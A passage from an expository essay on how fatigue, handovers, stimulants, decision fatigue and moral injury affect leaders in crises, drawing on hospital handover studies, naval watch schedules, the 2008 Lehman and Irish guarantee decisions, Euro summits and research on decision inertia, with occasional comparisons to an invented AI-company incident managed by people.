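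An organisation that sends its head of safety home after 12 hours therefore needs someone to cover the other 12. If the remaining staff take on that work on top of their own, they may make more mistakes than the tired head of safety would have.

### What is lost at a handover

A handover transfers information and responsibility from one person or shift to the next. The facts are usually passed on because they are in the notes. The outgoing person's reasoning is more easily lost, including why they rejected another explanation, what still worried them, and what would have made them change the plan. By morning, the person taking over may treat a guess made at midnight as an established fact.

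In the 2004 trial, this happened even though the researchers had prepared for it. They gave interns a computerised form and an hour of overlap each evening. Some teams used the hour well, but others did not, and the night intern was often unaware of the history of patients admitted during the day. The interns never fully adopted the form.

A second person can also catch mistakes. In the same trial, colleagues intercepted just over half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. One intern misjudged a patient's fluid balance by a factor of 100 and reported that the patient was stable. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for a reassessment. A senior doctor then found the error.

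I-PASS is the best-known attempt to keep the benefit of a fresh mind while losing less information. The name is a list of what each handover should contain:

- illness severity, or how worried to be about this patient
- patient summary
- action list, with who does what and when
- situation awareness and contingency planning, meaning what might go wrong and what to do if it does
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points and asks questions

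In the invented AI incident, the fourth item might be an instruction to halt training and wake the chief executive if engineers find a second intrusion before 6 a.m. The fifth would let the night lead ask who is allowed to order the halt.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested the method in nine hospitals and published the results as *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Along with the list, residents received training, senior doctors watched them hand over and gave feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign to keep the habit going. Relias Media's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (2015) points out that most earlier studies of handovers had covered only one hospital.

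Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026) reports that, over 10,740 admissions, errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The time spent on spoken handovers rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

Every hospital in the study adopted the programme, so there was no comparison group, and other improvements during those months could have contributed. That is less likely because injuries that better care could not have prevented barely changed, whereas a change in how sick patients were, or less careful counting, would probably have affected both preventable and unpreventable injuries. The study's design cannot show how much of the gain came from the list and how much from the coaching.

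A later study extended the programme to 32 hospitals with less financial support. Boston Children's Hospital, whose staff helped to lead the study, reports in *I-PASS this patient to you* that harmful events fell by 47%. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) explains that the residents reported the events themselves in surveys, which is weaker evidence than having observers follow them. The hospitals also had outside coaches and monthly reviews, so a company that only prints the list on a card would probably see a smaller fall.

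### Watches at sea and days on a fire

In June 2017 the American destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, and two months later the John S. McCain collided with another merchant vessel. The two collisions killed seventeen sailors. According to Stars and Stripes, investigators found that people on watch had been sleeping badly and were exhausted before both accidents. The Navy told its ships to adopt schedules that fit the body clock.

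Many ships had divided the crew into three teams, each with five hours on watch and ten off. Each team's watch therefore fell at a different time each day, so the body clock could not settle. With four teams, each can have three hours on watch and nine off, at the same times every day. Nita Shattuck and Panagiotis Matsangas at the Naval Postgraduate School had compared crews on the two patterns and found that those on the fixed one reacted faster, though the crews were on different ships with different jobs. The fixed pattern needs a third more people qualified to stand watch.

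The new policy proved hard to follow. In 2019 Admiral William Moran, then the Navy's second most senior officer, told Congress that "anecdotal feedback" suggested ships did not always comply. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated from a survey of officers that 14% were getting adequate sleep and 67% five hours or less. Ships' enlisted crews were about 15% below the required size in 2020, compared with 8% in 2016. In 2024 the same office reported that most members of the armed forces still slept six hours or less.

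Attitudes toward sleep were a problem as well as staff shortages. A Pentagon report described in Stars and Stripes found that some in the forces see needing sleep as weakness, and that only 26% of Army leaders encouraged their people to get enough. A rota therefore depends on senior people following it themselves. If a chief executive sends messages at three in the morning, everybody who reports to them will treat their own nights off as optional.

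American wildfire agencies limit the length of assignments as well as shifts. When a fire becomes large, an incident management team takes over, made up of a commander, the heads of operations, planning and logistics, and their staff. National standards call for one hour of sleep or rest for every two hours of work or travel, so a 16-hour shift requires eight hours off. The commander has to justify longer shifts in writing. An assignment normally lasts 14 days, not counting travel, with at least two days off afterwards, and managers need approval to extend it. The incoming team usually shadows the outgoing one before taking command under a written delegation of authority.

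This is the closest working model for a crisis that lasts weeks, because it covers managers as well as firefighters and replaces people without relying on anyone to admit to being tired. But its limits favor the employer. A manager who works 16 hours a day has eight left to eat, wash, phone home and sleep. If that leaves six hours in bed, the manager could end the assignment as impaired as the six-hour group in the two-week experiment described earlier.

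The rules come from experience and general research on fatigue, not from trials that compared 14 days with 10 or 21. Grace Vincent and colleagues (2016) measured sleep among Australian firefighters at wildfires and found that the firefighters slept less when shifts began before six in the morning or lasted more than 14 hours, and when they slept in tents or vehicles. People given the same eight hours off can therefore get quite different amounts of sleep.

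### Naps and sleep in advance

People will lose sleep on some nights even with a good rota. In 1994 Mark Rosekind and colleagues at NASA reported an experiment with 21 airline pilots on long flights over the Pacific. Twelve had a planned 40-minute rest in their seats, one at a time, while their crewmates flew the aircraft. The other nine had no rest period.

The pilots given rest periods fell asleep in 93% of them and slept for about 26 minutes. Their reactions stayed steady through the flight, while the other pilots' reactions slowed. In the last 90 minutes, recordings of brain activity and eye movements showed 120 brief episodes of sleepiness among the nine pilots without a nap and 34 among the twelve with one. During descent and landing, the pilots without a nap had 22 episodes and those with one had none.

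Those results are impressive for a half-hour nap, and they come from real flights. But the crews still built up a sleep debt over the trip, and the researchers measured whether pilots stayed awake and reacted quickly, not whether they made better decisions about the weather or a fault. The Pentagon report suggests napping for 20 minutes about two thirds of the way through a period without sleep, with about 100 milligrams of caffeine in chewing gum to reduce grogginess. An executive can use the same method before a critical moment, such as a call with a regulator, but the nap does not replace a night's sleep.

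People can also sleep more beforehand. Tracy Rupp and colleagues (2009) had half of 24 volunteers spend ten hours a night in bed for a week while the others kept to their usual hours. All of them then spent only three hours a night in bed for a week. The volunteers who had slept longer beforehand lapsed less often on the attention test and recovered faster afterwards. In 2015 Pierrick Arnal and colleagues found that 14 men stayed more attentive during a night awake if they had first spent six long nights in bed.

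It is unclear whether people store sleep or only make up for sleep they had already lost, because many adults sleep too little in an ordinary week. Either explanation supports going into a planned risk well rested. The method needs about a week's notice, so it suits the days before the release of a new model better than a sudden emergency. Both experiments mainly measured attention, and neither tested whether people could abandon a failing plan.

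### Awake is not the same as thinking clearly

Caffeine and modafinil, a prescription drug for sleep disorders, reliably keep sleepy people responsive. William Killgore and colleagues gave volunteers caffeine, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo after they had been awake for nearly two days. All three drugs improved alertness, but which drug helped with planning depended on the task.

The same researchers used the card-pack gambling game described earlier, in which players have to learn from their losses. In 2007 they reported that repeated doses of caffeine did not restore performance on it in people kept awake for up to 75 hours. In 2012 they reported that, after about two days awake, all three drugs made volunteers more alert but did not improve their choices. The studies had few volunteers and could have missed a modest benefit, but the results fit the earlier evidence that learning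 from bad outcomes is a separate problem from staying awake.

Schlitter and colleagues found that a short sleep only partly restores decision-making. An alert leader may therefore be more dangerous to leave in charge than a visibly tired one, because colleagues cannot tell from the leader's manner that their judgment has not recovered.

Modafinil may also distort how people judge their own performance. In 1997 Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau gave military volunteers modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo during 64 hours without sleep and asked how well they thought they were doing. Those on modafinil were overconfident, most clearly two to four hours after a dose, while those on dextroamphetamine judged themselves about as accurately as those on the placebo. This was a single experiment with 41 people, and a later study by Baranski found only a slight, statistically uncertain sign of the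 effect in rested volunteers.

Sleep loss alone does not make people overconfident about everything. In another experiment, published in 2007, Baranski kept 64 adults awake and working for 28 hours, and their confidence in individual answers stayed about as accurate as before. The six-hour sleepers hardly noticed their decline, but the two studies measured different things. A person may know that a particular sum is doubtful and still not notice that they have become slower over two weeks. For a leader, failing to notice the decline is worse than misjudging a single answer, because it affects the decision to keep working.

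Stimulants can also shorten the next night's sleep. Christopher Drake and colleagues (2013) found that 400 milligrams of caffeine, roughly four cups of coffee, reduced sleep by more than an hour even when taken six hours before bed. Modafinil lasts longer. Someone who takes either drug to get through an afternoon meeting may start the following day with more sleep debt and want another dose more strongly.

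### The weakening case for "decision fatigue"

A different explanation for bad decisions late in the day, common in popular advice for leaders, is that each decision uses up a limited mental resource. People would then decide worse as decisions accumulate, even after a good night's sleep. Business writers used this idea to explain why a president might wear the same colour of suit every day.

The most famous evidence came from parole hearings in Israel. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a meal break the rate returned to about 65%.

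Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who tend to lose, usually came last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took lawyers into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner identified another problem. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last few minutes with short ones, which are mostly refusals. His simulations showed that this habit could produce much of the apparent decline even if the judges never got tired.

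The psychological theory behind decision fatigue has also fared badly. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited supply, and called its exhaustion ego depletion. In 2010 a meta-analysis led by Martin Hagger put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But studies that found no effect had probably gone unpublished. When Hagger coordinated a test in 23 laboratories in 2016, with over 2,000 participants and a plan fixed in advance, the effect was 0.04 and might well have been zero.

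Baumeister reasonably objected that the task in that test had not tired people enough. Kathleen Vohs, one of his long-standing collaborators, then organised another test using tasks that supporters of the theory had helped to choose. In 2021, 36 laboratories reported an effect of 0.06 across about 3,500 participants. If a depletion effect exists, it is much too small to explain judges who go from granting most requests to granting none.

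Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2014) found that American doctors prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections more often as a clinic session went on. They may have been tired of deciding, or running late and unwilling to argue with patients. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), a study of nurses on a Swedish medical helpline, found no similar drift over their shifts. The nurses were working normal hours, so the study does not show that someone awake since the previous morning would decide as well as usual.

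## Exhausted officials in the financial crises, 2008 to 2015

VPM's *In Fed We Trust*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist David Wessel, describes the financial crisis of September 2008. By then, Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), had been working seven-day weeks, with conference calls past midnight, for more than a year. He joked that he would call his memoirs *Before Asia Opens*, because he and his colleagues so often had to make decisions on a Sunday, before Asian markets opened on Monday morning. Wessel writes that they did so "with insufficient sleep and inadequate preparation".

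Sleep researchers had not tested senior people like Bernanke and his colleagues, who faced problems that none of them had met before. Their experience is therefore closer to an AI crisis than any laboratory task is. But it is much harder than in a laboratory to tell how tiredness affected their decisions, because there is no comparison group of rested officials who faced the events of September 2008.

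### From Friday to Tuesday

Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, began the week of 8 September with over $40 billion in cash and assets it could sell quickly. It lost nearly $30 billion of that in three days. On Friday evening Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summoned the heads of the big Wall Street firms. Paulson and Geithner wanted a stronger bank to buy Lehman, and the other firms to finance the assets the buyer did not want.

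The officials knew less about Lehman than one might expect. Thomas Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, said in written testimony that the New York Fed had never supervised the firm. On Friday evening Lehman's own finance staff could not say how much cash was left until figures arrived from their offices around the world. The insurer AIG was also in trouble, but Insurance Journal's *Goldman, JPMorgan CEOs Pursued Private Rescue for AIG* (2014) reports that the heads of Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase told the officials on Friday, "That's another problem we're taking care of".

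On Saturday one possible buyer, Bank of America, agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead, which left only the British bank Barclays. By Sunday the Wall Street firms had promised about $30 billion. Officials then learned that Barclays needed a shareholder vote, which might take months, before it could guarantee Lehman's trades, and that the British authorities would not waive this requirement. The officials told Lehman's representatives that no government money was coming and that the board should file for bankruptcy before midnight. The parent company filed at 1:45 on Monday morning.

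The Fed lent Lehman's American trading subsidiary about $60 billion on Monday night to keep it open. Barclays bought much of that business later in the week and took over more than 100,000 customer accounts. The private rescue of AIG failed, and on Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend the insurer up to $85 billion. Geithner later said in court that the loan was necessary to prevent a second Great Depression, according to Fortune's *Former Treasury Secretary Geithner defends AIG bailout in court* (2014). AIG needed cash so urgently that the New York Fed paid out billions before the loan documents were complete (Carrier Management, 2014).

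### What the officials said about strain

Paulson described his condition most openly. He wrote in his memoirs that on the Saturday night he badly wanted to sleep and stood in his hotel bathroom looking at a sleeping pill. He avoided medicine for religious reasons and flushed the bottle down the toilet. On Sunday he called his wife and told her he was scared. Geithner later compared the crisis to a film about a bomb disposal team, whose members carry overwhelming responsibility and know that even a good decision may turn out badly. Neither man said tiredness had led him to make the wrong decision about Lehman.

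Baxter's remarks are sometimes used to make that claim for them. London Meditation Centre's *tiredness is costly* quotes a Guardian report that he had admitted to confusion among "exhausted" bankers and regulators, and treats this as evidence that tired people made costly decisions. His original remarks are in the transcript of the 1 September hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis (FCIC, 2010). He asked the commissioners to imagine that Sunday, with people at both the Fed and Lehman "having been up for several days", and said they might then understand why communications had been unclear. He did not use the word "exhausted", and he was not explaining why the government let Lehman fail.

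The unclear communications concerned a Fed programme that lent to investment banks against collateral (assets the Fed could keep if the borrower didn't repay). On Sunday the Fed widened the range of assets it would accept. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, testified that his finance staff told him the firm was saved, then came back forty-five minutes later to say the change did not apply to Lehman. Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, Harvey Miller, had understood that the Fed would lend only to the trading subsidiary, and only once the parent company had filed for bankruptcy. Baxter insisted that Lehman had the same access as everyone else before it filed, and cited a letter from the New York Fed as proof. He first dated the letter to 15 September, after the bankruptcy, then corrected this to the 14th.

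Tired people may well have misunderstood one another. But all three men still disagreed at the hearing, after two years to recover, and they had reputations to defend. If the Fed did restrict Lehman's access, as the economist Laurence Ball later concluded, then Lehman's staff had understood the message correctly and there was no misunderstanding.

### Law, politics or fatigue

Bernanke and his colleagues have long maintained that the law prevented them from saving Lehman. In an emergency the Fed could lend to a firm that was not a bank, but only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Fed bank making it. Geithner (2019) explains in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis* that this gave officials some freedom in valuing collateral, but they still needed a reasonable prospect of full repayment. They could not give a firm capital or guarantee its debts.

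Laurence Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, rejects this explanation. He found no sign that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate before the bankruptcy, or that legal doubts had held them back. He also worked out what a loan would have required. With realistic valuations, Lehman had assets of about $570 billion and debts of about the same amount, but $115 billion of the debts were unsecured and not due for at least a year. Even if everyone else had demanded their money at once, Lehman would have needed

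570 − 115 = $455 billion,

and it would have had $570 billion of assets to offer as collateral. Ball thought a much smaller loan, about $88 billion, would have kept the firm open for weeks or months, and that at least $131 billion of its assets qualified for the existing lending programme.

The first calculation leaves a limited margin, since the assets would no longer have covered a loan of $455 billion if they had lost about a fifth of their value in a panic. Baxter called a loan without a buyer a "bridge to nowhere", and JPMorgan's chief risk officer, Barry Zubrow, testified that investors did not seem willing to keep financing Lehman unless somebody bought it or otherwise resolved its problems.

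Baxter and Ball were partly answering different questions. Baxter argued that the Fed could not legally guarantee all of Lehman's trades while Barclays waited for its shareholders. Ball asked whether the Fed could have made a secured loan after the Barclays deal collapsed, and his case is stronger on that question. Baxter also told the commission that even with the legal power to give the guarantee, officials would have refused because of the potential cost to taxpayers, which is a policy judgment rather than a legal one.

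Ball's explanation is that officials feared the political reaction to another bailout and did not fully foresee the damage. He also concluded that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave it to the Fed alone. On 9 September, three days before the Lehman weekend, Paulson's chief of staff wrote that he could not "stomach us bailing out Lehman" because the press coverage would be horrible. Bernanke told Congress on 23 September that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds", and did not mention the law. He later said he had been deliberately vague because admitting that the government was powerless would have frightened the markets further. That is plausible, but it means his testimony cannot settle whether the government could have rescued Lehman.

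None of this rules out fatigue, but it leaves less to be explained by it. The political reluctance existed before the worst nights. Officials also knew a bankruptcy would be dangerous, since a Fed memo of 11 September had warned that Lehman had twice as many trading positions as Bear Stearns, the investment bank the Fed had helped rescue in March. If they underestimated the damage, they had begun to do so earlier in the week.

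The AIG loan is some evidence against blaming exhaustion for the decision on Lehman. By Tuesday the same officials had been under strain for two more days, yet they saw what had happened after Lehman and chose a rescue. If feedback blunting or threat rigidity had controlled their decisions, they would probably have been slower to change course. However, AIG may have had better collateral than Lehman, so the comparison is imperfect.

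Tiredness could have done more harm by causing officials to miss details. They learned only on Sunday that Barclays needed a shareholder vote, and a more rested team might have asked on Friday. Such an oversight would resemble that of the artillery teams, which answered urgent requests but neglected work nobody was demanding. But rested lawyers miss such things too, and no record shows whether anyone at the New York Fed forgot to ask or had no reason to suspect a problem.

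To separate fatigue from the other causes, investigators would need to know how long each official had slept. They would also need notes and drafts showing which options people were considering at each hour. If officials dropped an option at two in the morning without any new legal advice, political message or market news, fatigue would be a plausible explanation. The evidence would be stronger if colleagues who had slept and had the same information wanted to keep that option open.

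### The Irish guarantee

Two weeks after Lehman failed, the Irish government decided overnight to guarantee its banks' debts, a decision many people came to regard as ruinous. On the evening of 29 September 2008 the prime minister, Brian Cowen, and the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, met officials in Dublin because the country's banks were running out of cash. The heads of the two largest banks joined part of the discussion. Cowen's cabinet approved the guarantee by telephone in the early hours, waking some ministers. Before the markets opened, the government announced that it would guarantee almost all the debts of six banks and building societies for two years. Those debts came to about €440 billion, more than twice the annual output of the Irish economy.

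The banks had made far more bad loans than the government believed. Rescuing them cost the state about €64 billion, and in November 2010 Ireland had to seek emergency loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a profile of Geithner for the IMF, Wellisz writes that the guarantee turned a bank run into a far more serious government debt crisis.

Official inquiries found causes that went back well before that night. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the Irish central bank in 2009, reported in 2010 that some broad guarantee had been hard to avoid. He criticised this one for covering existing long-term bonds and some riskier debt whose holders could not have withdrawn their money quickly. Peter Nyberg, a Finnish official who led a later inquiry, found that the government had relied on poor information about the banks' health. A parliamentary committee reported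 in 2016 that officials had been discussing a guarantee since early 2008, which contradicted the popular belief that ministers had invented it overnight.

More sleep might have helped ministers limit the scope of the guarantee, though it would not have revealed losses that nobody had measured. Somebody had to go through a list of debts late at night and ask which ones needed protection. The ministers who answered the telephone in bed were even less able to ask because of sleep inertia, and they had little time to do anything except agree. It is still a guess that sleep would have helped, because a government that believed its banks were sound would have expected the extra guarantees to cost little at any time of day.

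### Was exhaustion the deadline?

In 2014, the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who became Greece's finance minister the following January, claimed that European leaders always settled their decisions at emergency summits on the debt crisis between four and five in the morning. They had held more than thirty of these summits. He argued that because the leaders set no time limit, they talked until they were physically exhausted and then accepted whichever position was most readily available.

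Exhaustion may affect a negotiation even when it doesn't impair judgment, because a tired leader who fully understands the terms may still accept them to end the meeting. The delegation with more people to share the work, or with a leader who needs less sleep, would then have an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case.

Varoufakis did not list summits with their finishing times, and he was already a strong critic of the decisions. Bad deals could also cluster around dawn without anyone being tired, because hard negotiations last longer and produce compromises that please nobody. Leaders also have a reason to negotiate all night, because a long fight helps them persuade voters that they could not have got more. A fair test would compare summits on similar problems that finished at different hours for an unrelated reason, such as a delayed flight.

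The Cyprus talks in March 2013 are a useful case because the ministers soon had to redo the deal. Euro area finance ministers met in Brussels on Friday the 15th and announced an agreement early on Saturday. In return for €10 billion in loans, Cyprus would take 6.75% of every bank deposit up to €100,000 and 9.9% of anything above. European rules were supposed to protect deposits up to €100,000, so the plan frightened savers well beyond Cyprus. By Monday evening the ministers were urging Cyprus to spare small savers. The next day 36 members of the Cypriot parliament voted against the levy, 19 abstained and nobody voted for it.

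A new deal spared everyone with up to €100,000 and put much larger losses on big depositors at the two largest banks. The parliamentary vote and public anger explain the change better than rest does, because the ministers also reached the second deal in the early hours, on Monday 25 March. They were under pressure too, since the European Central Bank had threatened to cut off emergency lending to the Cypriot banks after that day. Politics also helps to explain the first deal. Cyprus's president, Nicos Anastasiades, reportedly refused to let the rate on large deposits reach 10%, so small savers had to make up the difference.

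The Greek summit of 12 and 13 July 2015 fits Varoufakis's description best, though he had resigned a week earlier. Leaders of the euro countries talked for about 17 hours and finished around nine on Monday morning. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, were arguing over a fund that would sell €50 billion of Greek state assets. Near dawn they were reportedly ready to give up until Donald Tusk, who was chairing, told them they could not leave the room.

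The pressure on Tsipras came from Greece's finances and Germany's demands, not from exhaustion. Greek banks had been closed for two weeks, and the country was about to run out of euros. Before the summit, the German finance ministry had demanded in writing that Greece either accept terms that included the €50 billion fund or leave the euro temporarily. During the night, Tsipras got the fund moved to Greece and a quarter of the money set aside for investment there. The long meeting may have worn down both sides, but it changed the terms only slightly.

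The Greek case does support a narrower version of the argument. If tired negotiators accept whichever proposal is most readily available, whoever drafted it has an advantage. During an AI incident, a chief executive and a regulator who are still arguing at four in the morning may likewise sign the first draft from either side's lawyers.

### Decisions that changed afterwards

Officials did revise several of the decisions they had made in a hurry.

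| Original decision | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIG loan, September 2008 | The Fed cut the interest rate | Pressure from credit rating agencies |
| Plan to buy banks' bad assets, September 2008 | The Treasury invested in the banks instead | Worsening markets |
| Sale of the bank Wachovia to Citigroup, September 2008 | Wells Fargo bought Wachovia | A better offer |
| Cyprus levy, March 2013 | Small deposits escaped | Parliament's rejection and public anger |

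The AIG loan initially cost the insurer about 14% a year. The Fed's top lawyer, Scott Alvarez, said in court that the rate was meant partly to stop shareholders from getting a windfall, Financial Advisor reports. The Fed later cut the rate under pressure from ratings agencies, Baxter testified, according to Insurance Day's *Fed cut AIG interest rate under pressure from ratings agencies, attorney testifies*.

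Each case has a good explanation that does not involve sleep. Rest may still have mattered, because people often get new information and a night's sleep at the same time. The cases do show how much it helps if a decision can still be changed. Cyprus could drop the levy because parliament had to vote on it and the banks were shut, but Lehman's directors could hardly withdraw the bankruptcy on Wednesday after seeing Monday's events.

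### What kept the officials going

Phillip Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, gives a frank account of the Treasury, where he was assistant secretary for economic policy. In the summer of 2006 Paulson told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. They considered events such as the failure of a large financial firm, but wrote broad responses instead of a script for each one. Paulson also revived a group made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the two main market regulators. They met regularly and their staffs were in frequent contact, so the people on the Sunday calls had worked together long before the crisis.

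Geithner also describes close consultation with Paulson and Bernanke. Remarks in Financial History (2018) that appear to be his describe a group in which people could safely disagree and admit uncertainty, though leaders are not always the best judges of how safe it was to contradict them. Swagel, who was more junior, complained of chronic disorganisation at the Treasury and sometimes strained relations with the White House, so the trust among the three leaders evidently did not extend to everyone who worked for them.

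In March 2008 Treasury staff wrote down four ways to deal with a wider banking crisis: buying bad assets, insuring them, investing in banks directly, or greatly expanding government-backed mortgage refinancing. These became the basis of the $700 billion rescue programme that Paulson requested on 18 September. The early outline saved tired people from inventing every option that week and helped them switch from buying assets to investing in banks when markets got worse.

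It could not give them the legal power to act. Swagel believed Congress would not have approved any of the four options in the spring, and that Paulson and Bernanke could persuade it only once the crisis had arrived. Even then, the House of Representatives rejected the first bill. Time pressure also led officials to take blunt measures they would not normally have chosen, such as guaranteeing money market funds.

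There is less evidence that deputies gave the leaders any rest. Officials divided the work: Bernanke was in Washington while Paulson and Geithner handled the talks in New York, and Baxter and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke to Lehman's board on Sunday night. But this doesn't show that anyone else made decisions while the leaders slept. The Treasury had also lost an important deputy in July, when Robert Steel, its undersecretary for domestic finance, left to run Wachovia.

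The law made it harder to find substitutes at the Fed. An emergency loan normally needed the votes of five governors, and in September 2008 only five of the seven seats were filled. An exception allowed fewer to act if the others were unavailable. Four governors had used it that March to approve the first loan for Bear Stearns, which one colleague's absence on a trip could otherwise have blocked.

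Preparation also made a difference on the Lehman weekend. Geithner used to tell his staff that "plan beats no plan", and they had planned that, if no buyer appeared, they would let the parent company fail while the Fed kept the American trading subsidiary open. Lehman had prepared much less. Miller's law firm first heard about a possible bankruptcy in the week of 8 September, and could not speak directly to Lehman's staff until Friday evening because almost all the senior people were busy trying to sell the company. Lehman had a strong reason to avoid planning for bankruptcy, since any leak could have started the run it feared. An AI company might hesitate to draft a plan for a long halt in training for a similar reason, if it expected investors or rivals to hear of it.

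## Moral pressure on commanders and pandemic officials, 2009 to 2025

On the Lehman weekend, Henry Paulson told his wife he was scared. Such fear usually eases once the danger has passed, but people who believe they did or allowed something wrong during a crisis may feel worse afterwards, when they have time to think about it.

In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton described moral distress in nurses who knew the right thing to do but whose hospitals made it almost impossible. Ten years later the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated American veterans, introduced the term moral injury. According to *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care*, he meant a betrayal of "what's right" when the stakes are high, by someone in authority or through a person's own actions.

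In the invented AI incident, a head of safety would feel moral distress if they wanted to warn the outside server's owner but the company's lawyers forbade it. If the server belonged to a hospital and patients were harmed, the same person might develop a moral injury and still feel ashamed years later. Worry about a lawsuit or dismissal would be ordinary fear. These reactions call for different help. A frightened person needs protection, and a person in moral distress needs a way to get the decision reconsidered. A promise that nobody will sue does little for someone with a moral injury who believes patients died because of them.

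### How a moral injury may develop

Most later research starts from an account by Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009). In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, they widened Shay's idea to include failing to prevent a wrong or merely witnessing one. They proposed roughly this sequence:

1. The event conflicts with what the person believes about themselves or the world, and they cannot reconcile the two.
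2. They look for a cause. Lasting harm is more likely if they blame their own character ("I am a bad person") than if they blame the circumstances ("I had ten minutes and a wrong report").
3. They feel guilt about what they did and shame about who they are.
4. Shame makes them withdraw from other people, who might have forgiven them or seen the event differently.
5. Alone, they condemn themselves. They relive the event, avoid reminders and may sabotage their own lives, which seems to confirm that they are bad.

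On this account, a colleague who was present can help early on by reminding the person what they knew at the time. That will not be enough if the person did act wrongly, so Litz and colleagues proposed a treatment that includes making amends and imagining a conversation with a forgiving person whose moral judgment the patient respects. In a 2021 trial with 122 marines and sailors, a therapy that used some of these methods worked about as well as an established treatment for PTSD. The result supports the therapy but does not show that moral injury develops in the order Litz and colleagues proposed.

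### The dispute over measurement

Early questionnaires often failed to separate an event from the person's reaction to it. One widely used 2013 questionnaire had a single score for whether people had violated their own values and whether this troubled them, so a high score could mean many troubling events or a strong reaction to one. *Moral injury* (2019), a review of research since 2009, found that the measures varied too much to combine the results.

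The newer Moral Injury Outcome Scale covers only reactions, with separate questions about shame and violated trust. Its developers, in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*, distinguish moral distress from moral injury mainly by how much the experience disrupts a person's life. They also predicted that scores would be closely related to depression and PTSD, because they theorize that the conditions overlap. This theory is hard to test because a strong correlation would be equally consistent with the scale mostly detecting depression.

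*Moral injury in animal care workers* reports a correlation of 0.621 between moral injury and depression. Squaring that figure gives 39%, the share of variation the two have in common, and the paper treats the other 61% as evidence that moral injury is distinct. But some of the 61% is only random error in the questionnaires. Suppose each had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 means no random error. The correlation between the underlying conditions would then be

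0.621 / √(0.85 × 0.85) = 0.73,

and they would share about 53% of their variation. Moral injury could still be a separate condition, but less separate than the raw figures suggest. In the same survey, shame was moderately related to trouble with daily life (0.343), while violated trust was almost unrelated to it (0.045). By the test of disruption, betrayal had caused these workers distress more than injury.

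Moral injury is also hard to separate from the effects of fear, because one event can cause both. *Toward a dual process model of moral injury and traumatic illness* (Barr, Atuel and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the outcome depends partly on whether people see themselves as perpetrators, witnesses or victims. When Victoria Williamson and colleagues pooled 13 studies in 2018, exposure to morally troubling events explained about 9% of the variation in PTSD and 5% in depression. Both figures are modest, and most of the studies could not show whether the exposure or the symptoms came first.

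Another objection to the 2009 account, made in *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, is that it shifts attention from betrayal by leaders to a problem inside the individual. If employees are distressed because their leaders hid a danger, counselling may help them cope but leaves the danger hidden.

### Choices with no good option

Moral conflict can delay a decision as well as hurt the person who makes it. The psychologists Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and Neil Shortland have studied this in police, fire and military commanders. They call a choice "least-worst" when every option is likely to harm somebody. *Avoidant authority* gives the example of deciding whether and when to lock down a country in a pandemic.

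*Decision inertia in critical incidents* describes how people can get stuck on such a choice. In decision inertia, they repeatedly assess the situation, think of options and compare them, even though no more useful information is coming, until it is too late to act. A commander who waits an hour for a test result that could change the choice is not showing decision inertia.

Shortland and Alison argued in 2020 that the hardest choices are between two "sacred" values, which a person refuses to trade for anything else. An officer may feel an absolute duty both to protect the soldiers under their command and to spare civilians. More thought does not help, because the officer won't accept any trade-off between the two.

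Commanders also expect to answer for the result. Power and Alison (2017), in *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences*, interviewed 31 British commanders (12 police, 15 fire and 4 ambulance) about difficult incidents. They concluded that commanders became stuck when they repeatedly went over the possible bad consequences. A commander who may face an inquiry has a reason to look for one more fact to justify a decision, even if that fact would not change the decision. The commanders already knew how the incidents had turned out, so they may have remembered more or less doubt than they felt at the time.

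### A two-day disaster exercise

Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, observed such delays as they happened in an exercise with 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military. Over two days, the participants responded to a simulated disaster and planned the recovery. The researchers analysed how often the participants communicated, how, with whom and about what. Five experts then went through the exercise at their own pace to identify its turning points.

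When a problem involved several agencies and had no deadline or shared overall goal, the agencies communicated less with one another. They talked more internally and looked for information they did not need, and decisions stalled. The British Psychological Society, in a summary of the study, attributes the delay to the regret people expect to feel if they choose badly. It suggests setting clear goals and, where there is no real deadline, an artificial one.

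The participants were professionals working with other agencies as they would in a real emergency, which makes this study more relevant to a crisis than most laboratory studies. But it covered a single exercise, and the researchers did not vary the three conditions separately, so they could not tell which mattered most. Also, less communication between agencies does not always mean a worse decision.

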